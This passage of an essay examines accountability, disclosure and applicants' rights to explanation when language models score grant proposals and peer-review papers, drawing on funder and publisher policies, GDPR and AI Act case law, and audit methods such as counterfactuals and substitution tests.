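This reply seems right about the decision to deploy, which was the subject of most complaints about CRANE. It is less complete when the institution has been careful. A funder might test its judge on thousands of old proposals, publish the error rate and have two people check every rejection, but still turn down an excellent proposal because two paragraphs interacted in an odd way that no test could have revealed. It is hard to say that anyone deserves blame for this, and Matthias would count it as a gap.

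A conscientious human reviewer can also misjudge an unusual idea without being at fault, but people are still responsible for peer review. The reviewer can defend or withdraw the judgement, and the editor can send the paper to somebody else. An institution that uses a model needs some substitute for both. It may have a duty to reconsider a decision even if it is not to blame for the error.

### Putting a decision right without explaining it

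Being *liable* for an outcome means having to remedy it, for example by paying compensation or repeating an assessment, whereas being able to *explain* it means knowing what produced it. Nissenbaum wanted to keep liability and accountability separate because liability starts from the victim's loss, while accountability starts from what somebody did. A manufacturer may have to pay for an injury from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution and never finds out how the defect arose.

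CRANE could offer a second review without knowing why its tool had rejected any of the proposals. This makes liability attractive where models are opaque. An institution can accept it without waiting for progress in interpretability, and the prospect of redoing a whole call gives the institution a reason to choose its tools carefully.

A remedy without an explanation can still leave applicants worse off than they realise. Suppose the funder of the flood-forecasting proposal agrees to reassess it, and a person gives it a 5 instead of the model's 2. The applicants get their grant, but neither they nor the funder learns that their college's name lowered the first score. The funder may then use the same model in the next round, and applicants who are marked down for the same reason but don't complain will keep their low scores.

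The company that trained the model might be able to trace the effect of a college's name through the network but owe the applicants nothing, while the funder, which owes them a fair assessment, may be unable to trace it. The funder's contract with the company could require the company to help investigate complaints. Whether the law requires an institution to explain a decision is separate from whether the institution can explain it.

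### A labelled review with no score

In a pilot at its 2026 conference, AAAI gave every paper in full review one clearly labelled AI review, alongside at least two human reviews in the first phase. The AI review had no score or recommendation and did not replace a human reviewer. According to Biswas and colleagues, who built and studied the system, three of the association's governing committees and the conference's program committee oversaw the pilot.

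The system checked each paper in five stages, for its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It then drafted a review, criticised its own draft and revised it. The organisers ran about 30% of the papers through the main stages and inspected the results by hand before processing the rest. They saved the logs and intermediate reports from every stage for auditing. The system produced all 22,977 reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. OpenAI, a sponsor, covered the cost by donating credits.

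If one of these reviews contained a false criticism, the author would know that a model had written it, and the organisers could trace it through the logs. A senior committee member would still have to decide how much the criticism mattered. This arrangement leaves an identifiable person in charge of each decision, although the model is still just as opaque.

In the first phase, senior members and area chairs could read the AI review when they decided which papers should advance, but authors could respond to it only if their paper advanced. A false criticism could therefore have helped get a paper rejected before its authors could answer it.

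The organisers also ran a voluntary survey, with one questionnaire for each review, and got 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), respondents rated AI reviews better than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead (0.67 points) for identifying technical errors. They rated AI reviews worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points) and for making technical errors (by 0.22). About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among reviewers, senior members and area chairs, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

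Only 13.8% of these committee members said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% disagreed. There are three reasons to be cautious about inferring from these answers who made the decisions.

Biswas and colleagues point out that people chose whether to respond. Reviewers returned 1,305 questionnaires about AI reviews. Each of the 22,977 papers had at least two human reviewers, so reviewers could have returned about 46,000, and fewer than 3% of those came in. Area chairs, who have the most influence over the outcome, returned 12. Committee members with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to answer, which could have biased the result in either direction.

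The figure is also a report of what influenced a judgement, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments showed how easily people miss such influences. A reviewer who became less enthusiastic after reading the AI review might sincerely attribute the change to the paper.

Even a true rate of 13.8% could affect many papers. If three committee members considered each paper, and the AI review had an independent 13.8% chance of swaying each member, it would sway at least one of them on about 36% of papers (1 − 0.862³). That is not necessarily bad, since the review may have found a real error. But the model still played a part in the decision, even though its review gave no score.

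### What a signature is worth

Requiring a person to approve every rejection, the obvious remedy after a case like CRANE's, could leave that person taking the blame for the model's judgement. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes this risk in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system can absorb blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a confusing situation. The pilots received much of the criticism.

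The original CRANE triage doesn't fit this description, because no human operator stood between the tool and the rejected applicants. Blame went to the network and to UKRI. A hasty reform could create a crumple zone. Suppose a funder asks one member of staff to approve 200 machine rejections in an eight-hour day. That allows 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each proposal, which is too little time to read 4,000 words, let alone judge them. If an applicant later shows that a rejection was absurd, the funder can blame the person who signed it.

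Research on *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely on an automated aid in place of their own checking, suggests that the problem goes beyond lack of time. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), volunteers did a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid did not flag an event, volunteers who had it were more likely to miss the event than those who had only the instruments. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, many followed it even though other instruments, which they knew to be fully reliable, contradicted it.

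The review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, can affect teams as well as individuals, and is not prevented by training or instructions. It also finds that complacency, or inadequate monitoring of the automation, arises mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Both findings seem relevant to reviewers and panel members, who are experts with many other things to do. However, most of this research studied people in cockpits and control rooms, and reviewers have more time than pilots.

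People can also trust a model too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. A panel that had noticed one silly error by its model might overrule it where it was right.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, examined 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms in government. He argues that the evidence suggests people can't perform the required oversight. He also argues that the policies, by making it look as though somebody is guarding against mistakes, help to legitimise flawed tools and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at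 all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopted it.

La Caixa's figures suggest that sign-off can be more than a formality, at least when reviewers have a manageable number of cases and know that catching mistakes is their job. Its reviewers overturned 38% of the machine's proposed rejections, so they were clearly not deferring to it. But nobody knows how many of the 46 reversals were right, or how many of the 76 rejections that stood were wrong.

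A low rate of reversals would be harder to interpret. Two funders' models might each recommend 100 rejections, with one funder's checker catching all three wrong ones and the other's catching only three of 20. Both funders could report that a person reviewed every rejection and overturned 3%. To test its checker, each funder could add some proposals that an independent panel had already rated highly, label them as machine rejections, and count how many the checker overturned. Green thinks an institution should have this kind of evidence before it relies on human oversight.

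Accountability also depends on how the task is designed. The Clothworkers' Foundation, a British charity, has had two staff members assess each application to its open grants programme. According to Civil Society's *Grantmaking foundation announces trial usage of AI in assessment process* (2026), a commercial AI system will soon replace one of them in a trial. Staff will make the final decision if the person and the system disagree, and the system will have no authority to reject an application.

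Those limits are sensible, but they protect applicants less than they seem to. When the budget is fixed, an applicant can still miss out on funding because the system scored others higher, even if it can't reject anyone. Giving staff the final say matters only when they disagree with the system, and they will disagree less often if they see its score before they settle on their own. AAAI's rule for 2027 is a better safeguard because it requires human reviewers to submit their reviews before they see the AI review, which makes their first judgement independent of the machine's.

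### When the reviewer doesn't mention the model

All of these arrangements depend on the institution knowing where it is using a model, but reviewers can use one without telling anybody. In 2026 ICML, a machine-learning conference, ran a randomised experiment that compared a ban on language models in reviewing with a permissive policy, which allowed some uses and forbade others. The policy had almost no effect on decisions about papers. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% reported using a model, and of those under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported a use that it forbade.

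The two percentages measure different things, since any use broke the ban but only certain uses broke the permissive policy. That makes the higher figure for the permissive policy surprising. Perhaps reviewers who already had a chatbot open for permitted tasks began using it for forbidden ones, or perhaps they were more willing to admit breaking the rules. Both figures are probably too low, because some reviewers will have hidden what they did.

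The result on decisions is reassuring about the policies but is weaker evidence about the models, because the experiment compared two rules and many reviewers broke them. Suppose that 22.5% of reviewers used a model under the ban and 60% under the permissive policy (the second number is invented), and that using one made a reviewer 8 percentage points more likely to recommend acceptance. The difference between the two groups would be only 0.375 × 8, or 3 percentage points. Model use could also have changed individual decisions while leaving the average near zero, if it helped some papers and hurt about as many others.

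How often reviewers use models matters to authors even if the average decision stays the same. If 22.5% of reviewers under a ban use a model for every paper they review, a paper with four independently chosen reviewers has a 64% chance (1 − 0.775⁴) of getting at least one who does. The author can't tell which reviews involved a model, and the area chair usually can't either.

Reviewers are responsible for whatever they submit, even if a model wrote it, just as CRANE told applicants that they remained responsible for proposals written with AI. This rule is good for assigning blame, but it doesn't help anybody find out what went wrong. When an author disputes a criticism, the area chair asks the reviewer to defend it, and a reviewer who copied the criticism from a chatbot can get the defence from the chatbot too. To the area chair, the reviewer then looks like an informed expert standing by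 a considered opinion.

Undisclosed use also removes evidence that the venue would have had if it had run the model itself. AAAI kept logs of its AI reviews, but a private chat stays in the reviewer's account. Only the reviewer knows the model and the instructions, so nobody else can rerun the review with a different author institution to check for bias. If two of the four reviewers used the same model, their agreement looks like independent confirmation, and an area chair may reasonably give it more weight than either review alone.

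The author is then worse off in one respect than CRANE's rejected applicants, who learned that a machine had turned them down and could object to that. An author who receives an undisclosed machine review sees a decision that appears to rest entirely on human judgement, and has no particular reason to object to anything except the criticisms themselves.

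## What explanation do current rules require?

Funders and publishers have written many rules about generative AI since 2023, and most of them cover how reviewers may use chatbots. They contain much less about what a funder or journal owes the person it turns down. A rejected applicant who wants an explanation usually has to rely on data protection law, whose drafters had online credit and recruitment in mind.

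### The European Research Council's two principles

In March 2026, the European Research Council (ERC), an EU funder of basic research, issued *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*, a set of guidelines for its panel members and outside reviewers. The guidelines rest on two principles, non-delegation and confidentiality. Reviewers may not give an AI system the task of understanding or evaluating a proposal, and they may not send any part of a proposal to an external AI system.

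The ERC forbids reviewers from using a model even just to summarise a proposal on their own computer, where nothing leaves the machine and confidentiality is safe. It regards understanding the whole proposal as a core part of the job, and thinks that a reviewer who reads a summary instead can't evaluate the work as the applicant described it. For example, if the summary left out a second field season, the reviewer would be judging a different plan from the one submitted.

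Reviewers also may not ask a model to draft a review that they then rewrite, or to check whether a finished review misses anything important. They may use AI to search for background on the topic, and to polish or translate their own text as long as it contains nothing from the proposal. They may also use a secure tool to expand bullet points into paragraphs, although the ERC prefers the bullet points.

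The ban on checking a finished review with a model means that ERC applicants can't benefit from the kind of feedback that improved human reviews in the ICLR experiment. The ERC responds that deciding what matters in a review is part of the judgement.

These guidelines make the reviewer responsible for the judgement, but they don't require the reviewer to tell anyone about permitted uses, and they don't cover explanations to applicants. They bind only reviewers, so they don't restrict what the ERC itself could do with a model.

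### UKRI and the NIH

UKRI limits its reviewers in much the same way but gives itself more freedom to use AI. In June 2026 it signed a revised statement with Wellcome, Cancer Research UK and other funders. Wellcome's *Funders joint statement* says that the funders do not use generative AI to make funding decisions but may use security-checked tools to "process" applications. The statement does not define where processing ends and deciding begins, so a funder could describe even a triage like CRANE's as processing if people chose the winners from the remaining applications.

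*Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025), the Innovation and Research Caucus' expert advice to UKRI, had the same weakness. It recommended AI for administrative stages "such as pre-screening and classifying applications", and advised against it for peer review or final decisions. But pre-screening can include judging whether an idea is weak, which is much closer to peer review than an administrative check for a missing budget form.

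The changes that UKRI announced in September 2026 will start with a retrospective trial, comparing what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made. Models will not yet decide live applications. The trial could expose serious problems before they hurt anyone, though it will measure agreement with earlier panels, which were sometimes wrong. Applicants have little recourse in the meantime, as UKRI's *How we make decisions* states that funding decisions are final.

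The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has banned its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques since June 2023. *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) justifies the ban on grounds of confidentiality, because nobody can guarantee where an AI tool sends or stores an application. Reviewers must sign an agreement to comply, and the NIH may make exceptions for accessibility tools. The NIH repeated the ban in *Apply Responsibly* (2025). If the NIH ran a model on its own secure servers, the ban would still stand but would lose most of its stated justification. This change would not affect the ERC's non-delegation principle.

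NIH applicants get more explanation than most, for reasons unrelated to AI. According to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), at least three reviewers critique each application, and the applicant receives the critiques and the reviewers' scores on each criterion. If the panel discussed the application, the applicant also gets a final score.

The NIH has been cutting back the rest of the explanation it gives applicants. With more than 35,000 applications under review for a single round, it will keep the shortened procedure described in *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (NIH, 2026). Most panels will discuss 30% to 35% of applications instead of about half. The summary of each discussion will be a sentence on how far the panel agreed and a list of the main points behind the score, instead of a narrative. The NIH has also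 consulted on a proposal to stop reporting numerical scores. The American Institute of Biological Sciences opposed the proposal in comments published in September (AIBS, 2026). Without the scores, applicants would find it harder to notice when mild criticisms had come with a harsh score.

### Journals

Many journals look to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) for guidance. Its main document on editorial uses of AI, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in decision making*, dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. It discusses accountability, responsibility and transparency, but its recommendations don't bind journals. In June 2026, The Scholarly Kitchen's *Now Is the Time for AI in Peer Review* reported that COPE and other publishing bodies were working on the subject, and that reviewers and editors often lacked clear guidance.

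Publishers have set their own rules. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* forbids reviewers to put any part of a manuscript into an AI tool. They may use private tools to improve the wording of a report or to search for background literature, and should then name the tool and its purpose in the report. Reviewers remain fully accountable for their reports, and editors for the final decision. IOP Publishing's *Ethics for reviewers* also bans uploads and any use of AI to summarise or evaluate a manuscript. IOP may disregard a review that breaks the rules.

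Elsevier expects more detailed records from authors than from reviewers. It advises authors to save their prompts and the AI's output, and to be able to show an editor how they used the tool. Reviewers need to disclose only which tool they used and why. That may be enough while reviewers use AI only for wording, but Panda (2026) reports in *Using AI in peer review with confidence* that Elsevier is working to build AI support for reviewers into its own editorial systems.

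| | Must the author or applicant learn that a reviewer used AI? | Who is responsible? | Must anyone explain the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC | No | The reviewer, who may not delegate | Not under the AI guidelines |
| UKRI | No | Reviewers, with human oversight of final decisions | Not under the AI policy |
| NIH | Reviewers may not use it | Reviewers | Yes, through written critiques |
| Elsevier | Yes, through a statement in the report | Reviewers and editors | Not under the AI policy |

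Where these rules mention responsibility, they mean that a person must answer for the judgement. None of them gives an applicant the right to learn how a model contributed to a rejection. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (fourth edition, 2026) call transparency and disclosure necessary for trust, but the guidelines are not binding.

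### When does the GDPR apply?

Suppose that two hydrologists, Marta in Austria and Owen in Wales, each apply to a national public funder for a three-year project grant. At both funders, a model scores the proposals, and an employee approves the rejection of the lower-scoring half as a single list without opening any of the proposals. Marta and Owen are both rejected, and both ask why.

Marta can turn to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data. A scored grant proposal looks similar, so Marta's proposal and its score are probably her personal data.

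Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A notice that the funder "may use AI" isn't explicit consent. If Marta's rejection falls under Article 22 and no exception applies, the funder should not have made the decision solely by automated processing, however well it can explain it.

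Marta first has to show that the decision was solely automated, even though an employee approved it. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's deactivation of some drivers' accounts as solely automated, because the human contribution was little more than symbolic. An employee who approves a list without reading it contributes about as little, so Marta's argument is strong. It would be much weaker if a panel had read her proposal and treated the score as one opinion among several. Lawyers disagree about how much weight a person can give a score before *SCHUFA* applies, especially outside credit.

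The other test is whether the effect on Marta was significant enough. In their guidance, EU data protection authorities treat a decision as significant if it denies someone a job opportunity or affects their access to university. Being refused a fellowship that would have paid her own salary would probably qualify, because it resembles being refused a job, but being refused a small travel grant probably would not. Her project grant falls between the two, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on research funding. The funder might also point out that her university was the formal applicant, since the GDPR protects people and not institutions. A researcher whose paper was rejected would usually have a weaker case than Marta, because the paper can go to another journal.

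If Marta had applied to the ERC, her case would fall under a separate regulation for EU bodies, which has very similar provisions on automated decisions. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires EU bodies to give reasons for their decisions, whether or not they used a model.

### What the Court of Justice says must be explained

If Article 22 covers the decision, Article 15 entitles Marta to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in the GDPR's recitals, the introductory text that guides interpretation but isn't binding.

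The Court of Justice largely settled this question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. She asked the credit agency how it had reached that result, and the agency resisted, arguing partly that the information was a trade secret.

The Court held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation, both of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. Even if the system is complex, the organisation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

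The Court also suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how much a change in their data would have altered the result. Marta, for example, could be told that her proposal would have averaged 5 instead of 2 with another institution's name on it, which is what a substitution test measures.

A funder cannot refuse an explanation simply by calling its instructions or its supplier's model a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

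The ruling concerns the use of personal data, and lawyers could argue about whether the choice of a river basin is information about Marta or about her project. It is also unclear what she could demand if the decision was only partly automated. Article 15 requires information about the logic "at least" for decisions under Article 22, and lawyers disagree about whether those words extend the duty to other decisions.

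### Owen's position in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, in force since February 2026. Owen's funder no longer needs one of the three exceptions. It can make significant decisions solely by automated means if it provides safeguards, although tighter limits apply if it uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

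The safeguards require the funder to give Owen information about the decision and to let him comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. His position is weaker than Marta's, because she may be able to argue that the automated rejection was itself unlawful. But the safeguards would still give him more than most funders offer, since a funder cannot rely on its own statement that decisions are final if the law requires it to let him contest this one.

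The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Approving a list without reading it seems unlikely to qualify. It is unclear how much reading would be enough, and the government can make regulations on that point. The test for a significant effect is almost the same as in the EU, and the same doubt about project grants applies.

Owen also keeps the right to meaningful information about the logic involved. A UK court could consider *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* when interpreting that phrase but would not have to follow it, because the EU court ruled after the UK had left. Marta could therefore be entitled to a fuller explanation than Owen, even though the wording is the same.

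If his rejection is not solely automated, Owen has to rely on general public law, where an old case counts against him. The Institute of Dental Surgery in London challenged a research rating that had cost it funding, arguing that the funding council should have given reasons. In a judgment reported in 1994, the court held that the council had no such duty, largely because the rating was a matter of academic judgement. Later courts have required reasons in more situations, so Owen's lawyer could argue that the case is out of date. The case also concerned the judgement of human experts, and there seems to be no reported case on whether courts should defer to a model's score in the same way.

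### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives a person the right to ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so a panel that read Marta's proposal alongside the model's score could still owe her an explanation. The right applies only if the decision affects her significantly and she considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

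However, the right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The list includes systems that select job candidates, decide who gets a place in education, or assess whether people qualify for essential public benefits. It doesn't mention research grants. The right therefore probably doesn't cover the decision on Marta's project grant, even if that decision seriously affected her career. A model that chose among candidates for a salaried fellowship or a funded doctorate might count as recruiting staff or admitting students, but no court has decided this.

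It is also unclear when Article 86 takes effect. It has the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The more natural reading is that the right to an explanation has no practical effect until those rules apply, though a lawyer could argue that it already applies because Article 86 is in a different chapter. Owen could not use Article 86 against a British funder under either reading, and the UK has no equivalent.

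### What a funder can truthfully answer

Suppose Marta wins every disputed point and her funder has to explain the procedure and principles actually applied to her. The funder can use its files to list the documents the model received, quote the instructions, name the model version and state the score needed to pass. But it can't say which considerations led the model to a score of 2 or how much each counted.

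The words "actually applied" make this requirement harder to meet than a traditional duty to give reasons. An authority can usually meet the traditional duty with considerations that justify its decision, and a model can write those very well. The Court of Justice, however, asked for an explanation of what produced the result. A funder could send Marta the model's rationale, which would be clear, concise and about her proposal, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached its judgement.

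The Court's suggestion about changing the data would avoid part of the problem. If the funder can still run the same model, it can give Marta the results of a substitution test. But a funder that tested only her name and institution could truthfully report that neither mattered, even if a career break in her CV had lowered her score by two points.

Some laws require more than the GDPR. US lenders must give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit, and may not just say that the applicant's score was too low. French public bodies that base a decision about someone on an algorithm must, on request, disclose its parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting in that person's case. A lender or tax office can do this for a formula with twenty variables, but literal compliance for a language model would mean providing a file of billions of numbers.

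In a 2018 ruling on automated administrative decisions, France's Constitutional Council held that an authority must be able to explain to the person concerned, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm handled their case. It also barred authorities from basing a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control. A language model with fixed weights doesn't revise its own rules, so that ban may not cover it. The duty to explain in detail would still apply, and no funder that relies on a language model's score alone could currently meet it in full.

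## What would let an author challenge a machine evaluation?

The flood-forecasting applicants could challenge their score of 2 without a full explanation of what produced it. They would need evidence that something went wrong, and a person with the power to change the score. Funders and journals could provide much of this with existing methods.

### Disclosure and records

Applicants who know that a model scored their proposal can ask for tests that would make no sense with a human reviewer, such as scoring it again under another college's name. But the notice has to be specific. CRANE warned applicants about "initial assessment" but did not tell them that a tool might reject their proposals before anyone read them.

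A funder can easily disclose its own practices, but not what reviewers do in private. For 2026, ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for its output, but the disclosure rule works only if reviewers are honest. For 29% of main-track papers at ICML the same year, authors insisted on reviewers who had agreed not to use models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports that a detector classed only 52% of reviews under that ban as human-written. Detectors make mistakes, but so many reviewers admitted breaking the ban that an author can't safely assume a review is human-written just because the rules require it.

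Once the applicants know about the model, they or an auditor need enough information to repeat the evaluation. The funder would have to save:

- the text that the model received, which would show whether the software had dropped a table
- the instructions, the settings and the exact model version
- every output, including runs that the funder discarded
- the rule that turned the outputs into a decision, and any changes that staff made afterwards

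The exact version matters because a newer model may be much stricter or more lenient. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade student essays. Average severity changed in all five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same company, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One model became unavailable partway through the study. If that happened to the funder's model, a rerun on its successor might give the flood-forecasting proposal a different score for reasons unrelated to the college.

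Sunkavalli suggests keeping a fixed set of essays and scoring them again at regular intervals. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five changes. A funder could do the same with 20 old proposals. An auditor would then know how far the new model's scores had drifted on average, but not how the old model would have scored a particular proposal. Repeated runs also have a limit, because in the essay study averaging several of them made a model's scores more stable but no more accurate.

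### Criticisms that an author can check

Evaluators can tell a model to attach a page number and a quotation to every criticism. If the review states that the fieldwork budget covers one season but the quoted line lists two, the applicants can quickly prove the mistake, and nobody needs to know how the model made it. A criticism that something is missing is harder to challenge because there is no passage to quote. The review could list the sections the model received, and the applicants could point to where the supposedly missing item appears.

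Someone still has to compare the criticism with the paper. A second model that grades only the prose, like the one Chen and colleagues used, can't do this.

A correct criticism may also be too minor to justify a rejection. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) proposes that before a judgement influences a decision, somebody other than its author should check whether the evidence supports it, whether it interprets the submission correctly, and whether the problem is serious enough to justify the weight given to the judgement. The criticism of the single river basin would pass the first two tests, but it might fail the third if the funder had accepted other proposals with a single site.

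In a trial on one borderline paper, people checked a model's critique and a model checked human reviews. The four people who checked the critique found the task easier than ordinary reviewing. The trial shows that the procedure can be carried out, but one paper is too few to show that it leads to better decisions.

Authors can't challenge a judgement of how serious a fault is unless the review states it. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026) examined 288 AI reviews and found that when a review did not state its recommendation, inferring one from the tone or the list of concerns could be unstable. A venue that prefers machine reviews without scores, as AAAI does, could at least have the model mark which faults would be sufficient for rejection.

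### What would have changed the verdict?

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018) that people should be told what change to their data would have led to a different decision. This doesn't require anyone to explain how the model works. A rejected borrower might learn, for example, that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. The borrower could then dispute the £30,000 figure if it is wrong, or try to earn more.

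To find such a statement, a computer searches for an altered input x′ that gets close to the desired result y′ while staying close to the original input x. Roughly, it minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model's score, d measures the distance between the inputs, and λ sets how much weight to put on reaching the desired result. With a loan application, d can add up the differences in income, debt and so on. It is much less clear how to measure the distance between two research proposals. Adding a second river basin might take one sentence but cost the applicants a year of fieldwork.

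The smallest change that raises the score may also have nothing to do with the research. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had language models rewrite 60 papers submitted to ICLR, without any new experiments. AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and each rewrite cost about $0.25. For some papers near a threshold, the most accurate counterfactual explanation might be that the paper would have passed if a language model had rephrased it. Such an explanation would give the author strong grounds for appeal, even though it would be poor advice to a scientist.

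Many counterfactuals can be true of the same verdict. The funder could tell the flood-forecasting applicants that three basins would have raised their score to 5 and never mention that another address would have done the same. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, but the funder would still choose them. A better arrangement might let the applicants choose a few changes for the funder to test. They could ask about the career break, the local river or the college, and the funder would report the average score from, say, twenty runs of each version.

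### An appeal to a fresh reader

People tend to defer to automated recommendations, so an appeal is more useful if the reviewer who hears it has not seen the model's score or criticisms. But if the funder sends this reviewer only appeals, the reviewer will know that the model rejected them all, so the funder would have to mix in some proposals that passed.

A fresh reader might miss a real error that the model caught. The funder could therefore have the reader record a judgement first, then look at the model's criticisms and explain whether any of them changes that judgement. The applicants would get an answer from someone who had read their work and could defend the answer.

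A 5 from the reader doesn't prove that the model's 2 was wrong. Human reviewers often disagree with one another too, so an appeal is partly another chance at a good score. But the new score comes from human review, which the funder was presumably willing to rely on before it had a model.

Wang and colleagues also suggest keeping a record of judgements that influenced decisions and later turned out to be poorly supported. This could help people who never appeal. A funder that logged every reversal might notice after a few rounds that most involved small colleges.

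### Splitting the verdict into criteria

A score of 2 is easier to challenge if it comes in parts. Suppose the funder has the model score methods, importance and budget separately, and publishes the formula:

total = 0.5 × methods + 0.3 × importance + 0.2 × budget

The flood-forecasting proposal scores 2 for methods, 1 for budget and 3 on the remaining criterion, which gives a weighted total of 2.1. If the applicants prove that the model misread the budget and that it deserves a 4, the total rises to 2.7. If the threshold is 3.5, they know that the mistake didn't decide the outcome and that they should look at the methods score instead. The formula fully explains how the scores produce the total, but not why methods got a 2.

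Scores on separate criteria may not be independent, because a grader with a good overall impression tends to raise all of them. Psychologists call this the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges consider one criterion at a time for this reason, and Sunkavalli found that scoring each criterion in a separate call halved the effect. But the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites evidence that judging small pieces separately can make it harder to notice what is missing from the whole. AI reviewers already have the most trouble detecting missing information.

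Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, work in the other direction, from an overall verdict to criteria that nobody specified in advance. Their method for auditing a judge has three steps:

1. The judge reads two items, picks the better one, and then lists the qualities on which the winner is ahead.
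2. Another language model sorts the qualities from all the comparisons into a smaller set of named features.
3. A statistical model gives every item a score on every feature, choosing the scores that best fit both the verdicts and the lists.

The statistical model assumes that

P(first item wins) = σ(sum of its leads on all features + β)

P(judge cites a feature) = σ(winner's lead on that feature + γ)

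Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, β is the judge's bias towards whichever item comes first, and γ is its tendency to mention that feature. Suppose the first of two invented papers leads by 1.0 on rigour and 0.6 on clarity but trails by 0.4 on novelty. With β = 0, its chance of winning is σ(1.0 + 0.6 − 0.4) = σ(1.2), or 77%. If it wins and γ is −0.5 for each feature, the probability that the judge cites rigour is 62%, and for novelty it is 29%.

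They tested the method on two sets of 100 student essays, with four small commercial models as judges and 2,000 comparisons per set. The total scores agreed well with human grades (rank correlations from 0.77 to 0.92), but the judges weighted some features very differently. The spread of a feature's scores indicates how much that feature mattered to the verdicts. On one set, the spread for control of sentences ranged from 0.82 for one judge to 2.11 for another. An author could reasonably want to know that before submitting to a venue that used the second judge.

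Arnaudo and colleagues go too far in saying that every verdict can now be audited feature by feature, if the aim is to find what caused the verdict. The predicted winner depends only on an item's total, so the verdicts fit equally well however the total is divided among the features. The division therefore comes almost entirely from the qualities that the judge cited after it had already chosen. The fitted model predicted the winners well, with 72% to 85% less squared error than guessing. It predicted the citations much less well, with only 3% to 23% less error than a rule that assumed a fixed rate for each feature.

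The method therefore inherits unfaithful rationales. Suppose a judge favours papers from famous universities but cites only rigour as its reason. Those papers win more often, so the model has to give them higher totals. It can only attribute the difference to features the judge named, so the effect of prestige would appear as rigour. Applicants from a small college would receive a low rigour score, reported to two decimal places, which they might find more convincing than the original review. The instructions in the essay study also prohibited judges from counting length as a difference, so a judge influenced by length could not have reported this without violating them.

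The method could still help an auditor who combines it with a name swap. If changing only the college's name raises a proposal's score for rigour, this judge's rigour scores partly reflect prestige.

### Could a simpler model do the judging?

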